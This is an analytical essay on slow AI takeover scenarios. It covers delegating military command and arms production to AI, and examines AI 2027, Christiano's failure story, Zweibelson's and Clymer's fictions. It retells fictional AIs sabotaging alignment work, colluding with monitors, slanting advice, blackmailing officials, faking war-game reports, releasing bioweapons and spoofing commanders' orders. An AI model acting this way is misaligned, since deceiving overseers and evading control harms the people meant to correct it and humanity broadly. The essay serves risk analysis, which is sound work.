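# Giving AI Command of Armed Forces and Weapons Production in Slow Takeover Scenarios

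## What is handed over, and to what degree

Slow takeover scenarios describe an AI system gaining control over months or years, largely through decisions that people make willingly. The AI starts as software in data centres, with no soldiers, weapons or factories, and the people who own the data centres can cut the power. In these scenarios, governments supply what it lacks. Rival states, each afraid of falling behind, put AI in charge of drones, military planning and arms production, which gives the AI an army without it having to seize one.

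The AI in these accounts is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers and users intended. Training can produce such goals unintentionally because it rewards answers that score well, and where graders cannot check the truth, an answer that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. At the start the AI lacks hard power, which is the ability to compel by physical force, including the industry that sustains that force. In a sudden takeover it seizes hard power in hours or days, for example through a coup or a wave of hacking. In a slow takeover it waits, as in AI 2027, a scenario told as a dated story. There the AI decides against a coup because people could still "pull the plug", and they keep granting it autonomy until it can overpower them.

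### Three powers a government could delegate

A handover is the transfer of military decisions or weapons production to AI by people entitled to make it, which excludes theft. Military decisions and weapons production cover at least three different powers, and a government could give away any one of them while keeping the others.

Engagement authority is the power to decide to attack a particular target. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how three to six people in the war in Ukraine typically work together to hit one target with one small drone. The commander, who decides whether to strike, holds engagement authority. The others include a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and an engineer who prepares the payload.

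Operational command is the power to decide the aims, timing, movement and priorities of forces across a campaign. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, by CSIS's count. Somebody had to decide which aircraft would fly, in what order, and what other work they would drop, and very few of these decisions were about shooting at anything.

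Weapons design, purchase and production are even further removed from the decision to fire. In late 2025, the Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and the software to run them, with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Whoever decides how to spend money on that scale determines what the country will be able to fight with in a few years.

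The difference between command and production matters because each is worth much less alone. An AI with engagement authority over a fixed stock of drones has a force that shrinks every time it fights, while an AI that runs only the factories doesn't control where the drones go. The takeover accounts require one system, or several acting together, to hold both powers at once.

### The loop, and a scale with four steps

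Writers on military AI usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. Humans are in the loop if they must start each action, on the loop if they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they take no part. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop because they engage only targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop. The primer classes autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop because, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

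The label "autonomous weapon" doesn't show whether a person could stop the weapon, because the directive that governs US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also counts supervised weapons as autonomous. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* makes a more useful distinction by using "out of the loop" to mean that humans are unable to intervene.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the concept of a human in the loop helped with simpler, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. This seems right for software that feeds other software. A person can give the final approval, and so be in the loop by any definition, without having taken part in the earlier choices that put one option on the screen and excluded the others.

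A scale of delegation is more useful than the loop for judging a handover. It separates giving advice from drafting the decision, which the loop lumps together, and takes into account whether a person could act in time. It applies to staffs and factories as well as to weapons. The entries below are illustrations.

| Degree of delegation | Attacking a target | Running a campaign | Designing and making weapons |
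|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Software marks possible vehicles on a drone's video | Software forecasts when a brigade will run out of fuel | Software estimates what a new design will cost |
| The AI proposes and people usually approve | Software ranks targets; an officer signs the list | Software drafts the day's orders; a general issues them | Software drafts a schedule; a manager releases it |
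| The AI acts while people watch | A gun fires at incoming missiles; a sailor can stop it | Software moves convoys and drones; the staff can countermand it | Software orders parts and reassigns machines; a manager can halt the line |
| The AI acts and nobody can stop it in time | A drone beyond radio contact picks its own target | Software shifts forces faster than the staff can follow | Software alters designs across many plants before anyone inspects them |

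A system can easily cross the boundary between the last two rows without anyone noticing. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation, classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that it hardly counted. Supervision can also be missing because nobody arranged it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the monitoring may only have been undecided. Still, a system that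 acts while nobody in particular is watching belongs in the bottom row, even if it is officially described as supervised.

### Authority on paper and authority in practice

A handover can be formal, meaning the rules give an AI the authority to decide, or actual, meaning people keep that authority but approve nearly everything the AI proposes. The AI in AI 2027 gets most of its power through actual handover. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

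A list of what military AI can do is not evidence of a handover, formal or actual. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by the US firm Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage. The drones could have operated further down the table than the company and its customers allowed.

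Actual handover is harder to detect than formal handover. An officer who approves 98 of every 100 proposals may have stopped reading them, or may have checked every one and found the software to be good. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, offer a test that doesn't depend on the approval rate. They ask whether operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, whether they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge that the attack is lawful, and whether designers have tested the weapon and trained the people who use it.

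Misalignment makes this worse. A misaligned AI that behaves well while it gathers trust will earn a record that makes routine approval look sensible. When it later proposes something its users wouldn't want, that record won't help them, because someone still has to be able to recognize the proposal as bad.

The remaining concept is revocability, meaning whether people could still take back what they have delegated with losses they would accept. US policy covers the technical part. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. But being able to switch a system off doesn't make the resulting losses acceptable. A captain can switch off a ship's automatic guns in harbour without losing anything, but doing so as a missile approaches could mean losing the ship.

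Revocability doesn't fall steadily down the table, either. Nobody can interrupt an automatic gun mid-burst, but its crew can shut it down that evening. Planning software that only makes proposals might be nearly impossible to give up if the staff officers who used to draft plans by hand retired years ago.

### Three cases

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is the last defence against missiles on many American warships. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it first went to sea in 1980 and autonomously searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then checks for a kill. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, describes its purpose as responding automatically, faster than a person can, to threats seconds from impact. Putting the gun in automatic mode formally hands over engagement authority. A sailor may be watching, but within a single engagement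 the gun comes close to the bottom row of the table.

The handover is also very small. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so the crew delegates about twenty seconds of shooting at things that fly or speed towards the ship before someone must reload. People decide where the ship sails, when to put the gun in automatic mode and whether to buy another. The same ship may delegate less in its longer-range defences. In the engagement sequence that NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, sets out for the Aegis combat system, operators select the weapon, and the computer works out timing, intercept points and firing parameters.

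A targeting program whose lists an officer signs may be less safe than it looks. It is a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve or reject. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting, is broadly of this kind. Formally, the officer holds all the engagement authority, and under the directive software can cue and prioritise targets without the weapon counting as autonomous, as long as an operator selects them. Whether the officer has handed over that authority in practice depends on what they do before signing, which can't be determined from the signature alone.

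Power can also move to the software through the order in which it lists targets. If it ranks bridges above radar stations every day for a month, and the officers sign off on the list every day, then the software has set the priorities of the air campaign. That is part of operational command, and the software can gain it without anyone deciding to give it away.

The usual terms fit the factory scheduled by software least well. Suppose a program in a drone plant assigns the machines, orders the parts and sets the shifts, while a manager can overrule it. No one has delegated a decision to attack anything, and the Pentagon's directive covers only weapon systems. By the scale above, though, this is production with the AI acting while people watch. Speed is less of a problem than it is on the ship, since a bad schedule takes days or weeks to do harm. The danger is that nobody understands the schedule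 well enough to object to it, or could run the plant without the program. Scheduling is also only one part of production. In the scenario, the AI is the central planner of whole industrial zones and designs what they make, which gives it far more control.

On paper, current American rules stop well short of handing design over to AI. Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

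### An autonomous weapon is not an autonomous commander

Phalanx shows why the spread of autonomous weapons does not, by itself, bring the takeover scenarios closer to happening. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, traces American use of weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades, to munitions such as a 1945 glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its own targets with AI. But a Harpy does not decide whether there is a war, which front matters or how many more Harpys to build. Even if people fielded a million such weapons, each with its own narrow software, no single AI would command an army.

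Conversely, an AI could direct an entire campaign fought by human soldiers with rifles, without any autonomous weapons. Existing categories handle this badly. Just Security gives the example of "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside commanders. It is unclear where these systems fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS wants to close the gap by counting software that selects targets and directs the force as an autonomous weapon. That might well improve regulation, since the directive's safeguards would then apply to the software. But for tracking a handover, it is better to distinguish command from weapons, because only a commander's job includes deciding what the force is for.

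The Pentagon plans to be setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. This name can also mislead, because a human would command the autonomous weapons. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that under the proposal a four-star officer would lead the command, subject to Senate approval.

### The argument, premise by premise

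The accounts assume that the AI is misaligned, that it is capable enough to run a war, and that nobody with the power to stop it is convinced of the danger in time.

1. The handover would be decisive. An AI that holds operational command and weapons production has the hard power to overrule people, and without them it does not.
2. Rivalry would compel the handover. Each state delegates to AI because it fears that its rivals will, even when all would be safer if none did. This is the race premise. (A state might also delegate to save money or its soldiers' lives, so the conclusion could survive without it, but the accounts lean on it heavily.)
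3. Rulers would risk it. People whose first concern is usually to stay in power would arm a force that could turn on them.
4. Military rules and habits would permit it, whether by a formal grant of authority or by officers approving whatever the software proposes.
5. Factories could deliver it. Industry under AI direction could turn out weapons and robots in sufficient numbers, and soon enough, for control of them to matter.
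6. People could not take it back. By the time they recognised the misalignment, revoking the handover would be beyond them or would cost more than they would accept.

Therefore a misaligned AI could come to hold the force it needs to rule without ever having fought for it.

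## How the scenarios tell it

The six premises come from stories, and the stories disagree about more than the bare argument suggests. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the longest one in *AI 2027*, which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, from 2025 to about 2030. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still call much of the result guesswork. A story like this can show that one step could plausibly lead to the next, but not that the whole chain is likely. Every extra detail lowers the odds that all the events happen, even though it makes them easier to picture.

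The plot splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. A yes vote leads to the "race" ending, and a no vote leads to the "slowdown" ending.

### The race ending, decision by decision

The AI is Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to some copies makes them better at certain alignment tasks (work on giving AI the intended goals), as one would expect if the unaltered model had been secretly sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover, sometimes in tasks that give no reason for it, but the probes are known for false alarms. When the company's human researchers learn of this, they circulate a worried memo, which a whistleblower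 leaks to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some retraining that makes the warning signs go away. The vote doesn't give Agent-4 any weapons, but it lets Agent-4 keep designing its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 builds to protect Agent-4's interests.

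Two months earlier, in August 2027, the President asks whether it is safe to put these systems into military command-and-control networks. OpenBrain, which sells the systems, assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. The scenario, written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes no second opinion. Officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but it plays no further part in this ending.

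In November 2027 Agent-5 shows the Oversight Committee prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy. It could optimise power plants, lobby the government, help the military with defence research and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain grants the autonomy in all of these areas, based on demonstrations that Agent-5 prepared and a few months in which nothing has visibly gone wrong. This is the first transfer with any military content, and it is made by a company. OpenBrain leaves its monitoring in place, but Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system, and the most capable monitor, Agent-4, is colluding with it.

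By this point China is desperate for a way out. It is three months behind, and the General Secretary's own safety researchers have frightened him by arguing that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. This fits oddly with the story's reliance on the race premise, since the trailing country wants to stop and the leading country keeps racing in order to win.

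In December the administration widens access to Agent-5 because it keeps proving useful. Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can now talk to it directly, with separate copies on secure machines for classified matters. Formally, Agent-5 can only advise, but it is on course to know everything of consequence in the US government within a few months, and it slants its advice and trades favours between politicians. Its users also come to depend on it, and the narrator says losing access would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 is therefore already becoming harder to remove, although no general has yet handed over a decision.

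The AI Futures Project says that Agent-5 wouldn't need superhuman persuasion to lead senior officials this way, and that the plot would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to underestimate the skill required. A typical lobbyist might well win the defence contract, but Agent-5 also has to keep every sceptic in the company and the government from getting proof for more than two years, and occasionally has to blackmail someone.

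The military handover comes in mid-2028 and takes up only a few sentences. The narrator thinks people had probably already lost control by then. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist all this could be ready within a few months. Despite their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, the top commanders speed up Agent-5's deployment into the armed forces and the arms industry.

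The story's evidence for the threat is Agent-5's own account of it. A note in the scenario lists what Agent-5 might offer the military in return, including taking over intelligence analysis, which would leave Agent-5 checking its own report of the threat.

The commanders clearly hand weapons design and production to the AI, but it is less clear that they hand over operational command. The same note includes "Agent-5 but for command and control", on the grounds that Agent-5 proves to be by far the best American strategist in every war game and simulation. But no scene shows a president or a general giving it command of a campaign. Readers have to infer this from the phrase about taking humans out of the loop, which may mean no more than engagement authority over particular weapons. This gap matters for an argument that needs one system to hold both command and production, though it would not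 be hard to fill.

In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument to their own side. By then DeepCent-2, Agent-5's Chinese counterpart, has worked out what Agent-5 is planning, and the two have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. Each military is therefore arming itself on the advice of an AI that is secretly cooperating with the enemy's AI. The warnings also become true, because each country's build-up is the threat the other was warned about. The governments really are rivals, and although the AIs have somewhat different goals, they have more to gain from that rivalry than from competing with each other.

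By 2029 America and China both have swarms of tiny poisonous drones and new nuclear missiles. After much debate, with AI help on both sides, the governments agree to end the build-up and replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. International monitors watching each country replace its chips can confirm that the new model is running, but not what its goals are. The two misaligned AIs designed it, along with its hardware, as a compromise between their own goals. The governments have now put both arsenals under one AI with no rival. People know they would lose if it turned on them, and they trust it more with each week that passes without trouble.

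Consensus-1 still asks for permission to build factories where people live, and gets it. Then, in mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines. No human decides anything at this stage. Most of the killing is done with biological weapons that nobody in the story gave Consensus-1, and very little with the drones that governments spent so much to acquire.

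### The slowdown ending builds a robot army too

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, catches the isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds a new series of models. The staff can read the reasoning of Safer-1 and Safer-2 in plain English, and Safer-2 is aligned.

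Even in this branch, AIs gain control of weapons. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out three strategies for dealing with China: hold back, race for a crushing military advantage, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. OpenBrain buys car plants and converts them to build robots under AI direction, and the Pentagon gets first priority on the output. Most of the robots work in factories and on construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. The robot army is much smaller than the human armies but far more advanced. It frightens the public, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the arms race compels both sides to keep going and to trust their AIs more and more.

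So the vote decides whether the American AI is aligned, but the handover happens either way, which makes the slowdown ending less comforting than its outcome suggests. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human, and the case for its safety rests on tests written mostly by AIs. The alignment team knows that if it has made a mistake, it will find out too late. The team is better off than in the race ending because people could follow the earlier models' reasoning. But the officials who give Safer-4 a role in the military still can't check its goals themselves, and the outcome is good because those goals happen to be good.

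The Chinese government fares worse. It doesn't fully trust its AI at first, but DeepCent-2 proves itself in the military and as an adviser, and it produces a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes, though the Americans suggest it may have sabotaged them. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4 in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs hide this bargain in a peace treaty that both publics welcome.

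Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China. The government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows, with help from drones, and then elections. The narrator treats this as good news, but for China's rulers it is the outcome described in the takeover argument, since they armed a force they couldn't inspect and it removed them. In America, meanwhile, the small circle of people whom the AIs obey holds real control. The AI Futures Project recommends neither branch as a plan.

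### Behind schedule, but not by much

The real world has been moving more slowly than the scenario. In a July 2025 note, the AI Futures Project pushed back by a year and a half its median date for AI that codes better than the best human programmers. In November it added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates somewhat later. Early the next year, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the overall figure to about 70–90%.

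According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that made its own estimates alongside the forecasters', three of the forecasters moved towards its later dates during 2025, and two of those three moved back to earlier dates in early 2026.

If events after April 2025 unfold at a constant 70–90% of the scenario's original speed, the military handover moves from mid-2028 to between late 2028 and late 2029. This estimate is crude because the scenario speeds up as AI takes over AI research, and the delay could grow or shrink at that point. None of these figures tests the scenario's military events, almost all of which happen after 2026. Governments could also adopt AI much faster or slower than companies improve it.

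### A takeover that no AI plans

Agent-5 schemes from the day OpenBrain switches it on. An older story reaches a similar outcome without scheming, so it may be relevant even to readers who find Agent-5's scheming hard to believe. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes AI systems that only ever try to make things look good to the people checking on them. Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote it partly to leave out the complications that come with treachery.

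The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping. Defence contractors use it to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects AI to manage the drones in combat too, because the fighting will be too fast for people to follow. American defence officials are scared because they no longer know what a war would look like. But their top priority is still to keep the boom moving as fast in America as in China, since falling even a few years behind might make the country irrelevant. AI gains control through many purchases that each make sense, without a committee vote or a single moment of handover.

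As the systems improve, people lose the ability to judge how they work. They can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or what would happen in a battle with billions of drones, so they judge by results. The products sell, investors get paid, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a later talk, explains how this changes training. When people can't assess a proposed action, they carry it out, measure what happened and reward the AI according to how much they like the measurement. An AI trained this way can score well either by improving the world or by making the measurement look better.

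In one war game, the American drones let the enemy take a city, provided they can corrupt the communications coming out of it so that everything looks fine. This counts as a success under the scoring in use. People discover this and respond sensibly by adding satellites and other independent indicators. In other fields, they impose large penalties whenever a good result later turns out to be false.

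The story depends on whether this solves the problem. An AI punished for a deception could learn not to deceive, or to deceive only when nobody will ever find out. Christiano says in the talk that it is very unclear which one training would produce. The records would look the same either way, because the detected deceptions would stop in both cases.

The incident also weakens some of the evidence in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5's claim to be a great strategist rests on war games and simulations. A war game score is only as reliable as the reports the umpires use. The organisers could take the obvious precaution of keeping the AI away from those reports, but that would protect them only against the kinds of cheating they had thought of.

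Late in Christiano's story, automated procurement systems buy the army's equipment from fully automated contractors, and even the people in charge of the army can't understand that equipment. People could still shut all of this down at this point, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the AI systems have forecasts ready to show what would happen. So the systems keep running until people can no longer stop them. Even after taking a factory apart, inspectors can't tell whether it makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors always report that nothing is wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people can follow, and people gradually stop listening.

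Then the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows it. Machines destroy or corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The AI systems had learned to prevent bad reports, and permanently controlling the reporting turned out to be a very reliable way to do that, though none of them had been working towards ruling anyone.

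In the talk, Christiano explains why thousands of separate AI systems might all fail together by comparing the situation to a coup. A single rogue system would face others ready to expose it, so each AI behaves as long as it expects the others to crush a rebellion, and joins in once it expects them to join too. A war could set off a rebellion by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. On this view, putting AI in charge of the fighting gives it force and makes it more likely to have an opportunity to use it.

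The answer depends on the most capable systems sharing the same flaw. Christiano thinks this is plausible for AIs produced in a similar way, but armed forces that bought from developers with quite different training methods might have less of the problem. An audience member asked whether a takeover might happen first in one place, such as North Korea. Christiano replied that local failures could be a great source of evidence, but if people merely trained the systems not to repeat them, the systems might learn that small rebellions fail and only big ones are worth trying.

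In the talk he puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and he doesn't present any of this as the expected future. In the 2021 story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the result worse than he expected, each perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. The strange period also lasts about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He would find the story significantly less scary if the change were much slower, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

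He does agree with the slowdown ending that AI systems acting together could overpower humanity, even in his optimistic futures. In those futures, the systems don't want to, and people waited until they had good reason to be confident of this.

### A handover that starts the war

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, opens with a short piece of fiction. In 2027, the US government seizes OpenAI's most advanced system, and China develops its own, partly through theft. After three years of great prosperity, the American AI begs the country's leaders for unrestricted access to all defence systems, insisting that only AI control can stop the Chinese AI from destroying the free world.

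On 27 May 2030 the American AI takes total control of national security and homeland defence. The story leaves out who agreed to this and on what evidence. Within twelve hours the Chinese AI calculates that the threat is close to certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other invisibly, along with nearly all advanced technology. Neither attacks people directly, in keeping with a rule policymakers had set for the American systems, but humanity is left living in seventeenth-century conditions.

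The pitch to the leaders is almost the same as Agent-5's, but these AIs fight, whereas those in *AI 2027* make a deal. The American AI may not be misaligned, since nothing in the story rules out that it sincerely believed its warning. The disaster comes from how the rival interprets the handover. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, both governments delegate at about the same time, and neither treats the other's decision as a reason to strike first. Zweibelson's version is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain how the destruction happens, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

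In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain no longer dominates, because two American competitors are only a month behind it. This matters for the handover because the secret bargain in *AI 2027* requires only two AIs to keep quiet. With several AIs of similar strength in one country, one might warn the government about another, although the government would then have to work out which to believe.

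The table leaves out that last scenario and compares the four stories in which AI ends up in charge of armed force.

| Account | What people hand over | Why | Who does it | What the AI does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Defence research, then weapons design and production; command by implication | Fear of Chinese weapons, on the AI's word | OpenBrain first, then US commanders; their Chinese counterparts do the same | Merges with its rival, waits, then kills nearly everyone with bioweapons and the survivors with drones |
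| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Robot factories, weapons production and growing military trust | The President chooses to race for military advantage | The President and OpenBrain; China's leaders | The American AI stays loyal to those who control it; the Chinese AI betrays its government and helps a coup |
| Christiano's story | Procurement, arms manufacture and the running of the army | Competition with China, and good measured results | Many buyers and officials, with no single decision | Keeps the reports good, and finally seizes the means of reporting |
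| Zweibelson | All national security and homeland defence systems at once | The AI insists that nothing else can stop China's AI | US leaders, apparently | Fights the Chinese AI, and the two destroy modern technology |

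## Whether the handover is the decisive step

People can stop an AI in a data centre by cutting the power, or by sending soldiers if whoever runs the building refuses. The AI also needs people to staff the power stations, repair the cables and make replacement chips. An AI that turned on everyone while it still needed them would lose, because soldiers would shut it down or, some weeks later, something would break and nobody would repair it.

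The case for the first premise is that the handover removes both these checks. If an AI commands the forces that would have to storm the data centre, nobody is left to carry out an order to shut it down. If it also runs factories that make robots, and the robots run the power stations, it no longer needs the workers. On the industrial half, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of AI 2027's co-authors, says that the faster misaligned AIs automate the economy, the sooner they can kill everyone "without the lights going out".

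The two checks disappear at different times. In the race ending, American commanders bring Agent-5 into the armed forces in mid-2028, while people who have lost their jobs to AI are still pouring into the new industrial zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones make a million robots a month by the end of that year, but people don't realise that they are obsolete until late 2029. So for perhaps a year Agent-5 has weapons and still needs a human workforce. But an AI with an army could force people to keep working, so losing the military check also weakens the labour check.

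The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 found that today's AI isn't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also notes that some recent agents have acted autonomously and maliciously. Axios says AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A government could grant that access just by authorizing it, and control of weapons would help AI a great deal in resisting shutdown.

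### Necessary, sufficient or irreversible

"Decisive" can mean three things here. The handover is necessary if no AI could take over without it. It is sufficient if it gives a misaligned AI enough power to take over with no further help. It is irreversible if people couldn't undo it without consequences they would find unacceptable.

A president who puts a disloyal general in charge of the capital's garrison may have given him sufficient troops for a coup, but the appointment is reversible because the president can still dismiss him. A government that scraps its last shipyard has done something almost irreversible, but it hasn't given anyone the means to overthrow it. A trusted adviser may end up running a country without commanding any soldiers, in which case an army wasn't necessary.

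The first premise is that giving an AI command of armed forces and weapons production is both necessary and sufficient for it to overrule people. Irreversibility is a separate premise, the sixth. A simple way to test the first premise is to remove the handover from each story and ask whether the AI still wins.

### AI 2027 without the army

If the American commanders in the story acted on their discomfort in mid-2028 and refused to deploy Agent-5, they would probably only delay the handover. Agent-5 would still control all of OpenBrain's computing power, and most senior officials would still rely on its advice. It would also have already subverted its monitors and made a secret agreement with its Chinese counterpart. It could ask again a month later, or suggest to the President that he needs more forward-looking generals.

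The narrator of Kokotajlo and colleagues' story dates the loss of control to before the military deployment, calling December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Yet in that same month Agent-5 decides against a coup because people could probably still switch it off, and the story describes nothing between then and mid-2028 that removes this ability. Instead, people become less likely to use it. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee call a halt, and makes sure that none appears. Meanwhile, the people who warn about Agent-5 have predicted so many disasters that didn't happen that they have become a joke.

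On this reading, political capture decides the outcome and the handover makes it irreversible. The handover still matters because Agent-5 has to keep fooling people every week until then, and a defector or a lucky experiment could undo months of work. America is also due to elect a president in November 2028, and a new administration might re-examine whether Agent-5 can be trusted. If it discovered the deception before the military deployment, it could still shut Agent-5 down. Two years later, it might have the same proof but be unable to act on it, because everyone knows by then that the AI would win a fight.

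How much the army matters also depends on how good Agent-5 is at politics. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that even without superhuman persuasion, investors would fund a superintelligence and the government would support it for fear of China. That may be true, but the case that political capture decides the outcome by December 2027 is weaker without such persuasion, because a less persuasive Agent-5 would be easier to remove from the White House and would need weapons more to protect itself once people changed their minds.

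The reliance on biological weapons in 2030 also counts against the first premise. Agent-5 might have been able to make similar weapons in 2028, without an army. But using them then would have killed the people who ran the power stations, and Agent-5 didn't yet have enough robots to replace them. So the ending depends more on the industrial half of the handover than on the military half. Until 2030, the drones presumably discourage anyone from interfering with the factories.

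### Stories in which the handover does more

Christiano's story most strongly supports the claim that the handover is necessary. Without armed machines under AI control, a few engineers with a police escort could enter the data centres and correct the false reports. But the handover isn't sufficient in that story, because AI is running weapons and procurement well before the collapse, and people keep control until many separate systems fail at once.

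In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China's rulers might well have survived if human police and soldiers, rather than AI, had been in charge of suppressing the protests, so the handover was close to necessary for their fall. The American half of that ending doesn't test whether the handover is decisive, because Safer-4, the American AI, is aligned.

In Zweibelson's short story, the handover triggers the war and the damage is nearly irreversible, but neither AI ends up ruling anyone. The story therefore supports a claim about war rather than takeover.

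### An AI that cannot wait

The clearest case against the handover being necessary is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a 2025 short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. In it, U3, a model built by an invented company called OpenEye, considers waiting for a handover and decides that it can't wait. Clymer calls the scenario his worst nightmare and says that he doesn't expect progress to be so fast or AI so hard to control.

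By March 2026 in the story, U3 has secretly taken over OpenEye's data centres and can falsify any safety experiment run there. Copies of it are spreading to other countries' data centres, and it buys more chips with money it earns online. It has no army, but it might have been able to get one by waiting. OpenEye's defence arm already works with about thirty teams in government agencies and contractors, and when America and China agree to limit the deployment of dramatically superhuman AI, they exempt military use.

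U3 doesn't have time to wait for heads of state to put it into their armed forces, because rival AIs are growing stronger every day. Some of these rivals are loyal to their makers, and one has accused U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the accusation because companies that are behind have an obvious motive to call the leader reckless, but U3 can't count on them to keep ignoring it. So it secretly develops a biological weapon, using human staff who believe they are working on a cure.

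Even with such a weapon, U3 expects the surviving submarines and fighter pilots to hit back, so it arranges for the strongest militaries to weaken each other first. It plants false intelligence that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and convinces Beijing that America is planning to attack China's AI supply chain. Each side's preparations seem to confirm what the other has heard. U3 then calls an American warship off Taiwan, imitates a commander's voice, gives the correct authentication codes, and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The President decides that war was probably coming anyway, and Congress authorises force. Within two weeks both countries have used most of their conventional long-range missiles.

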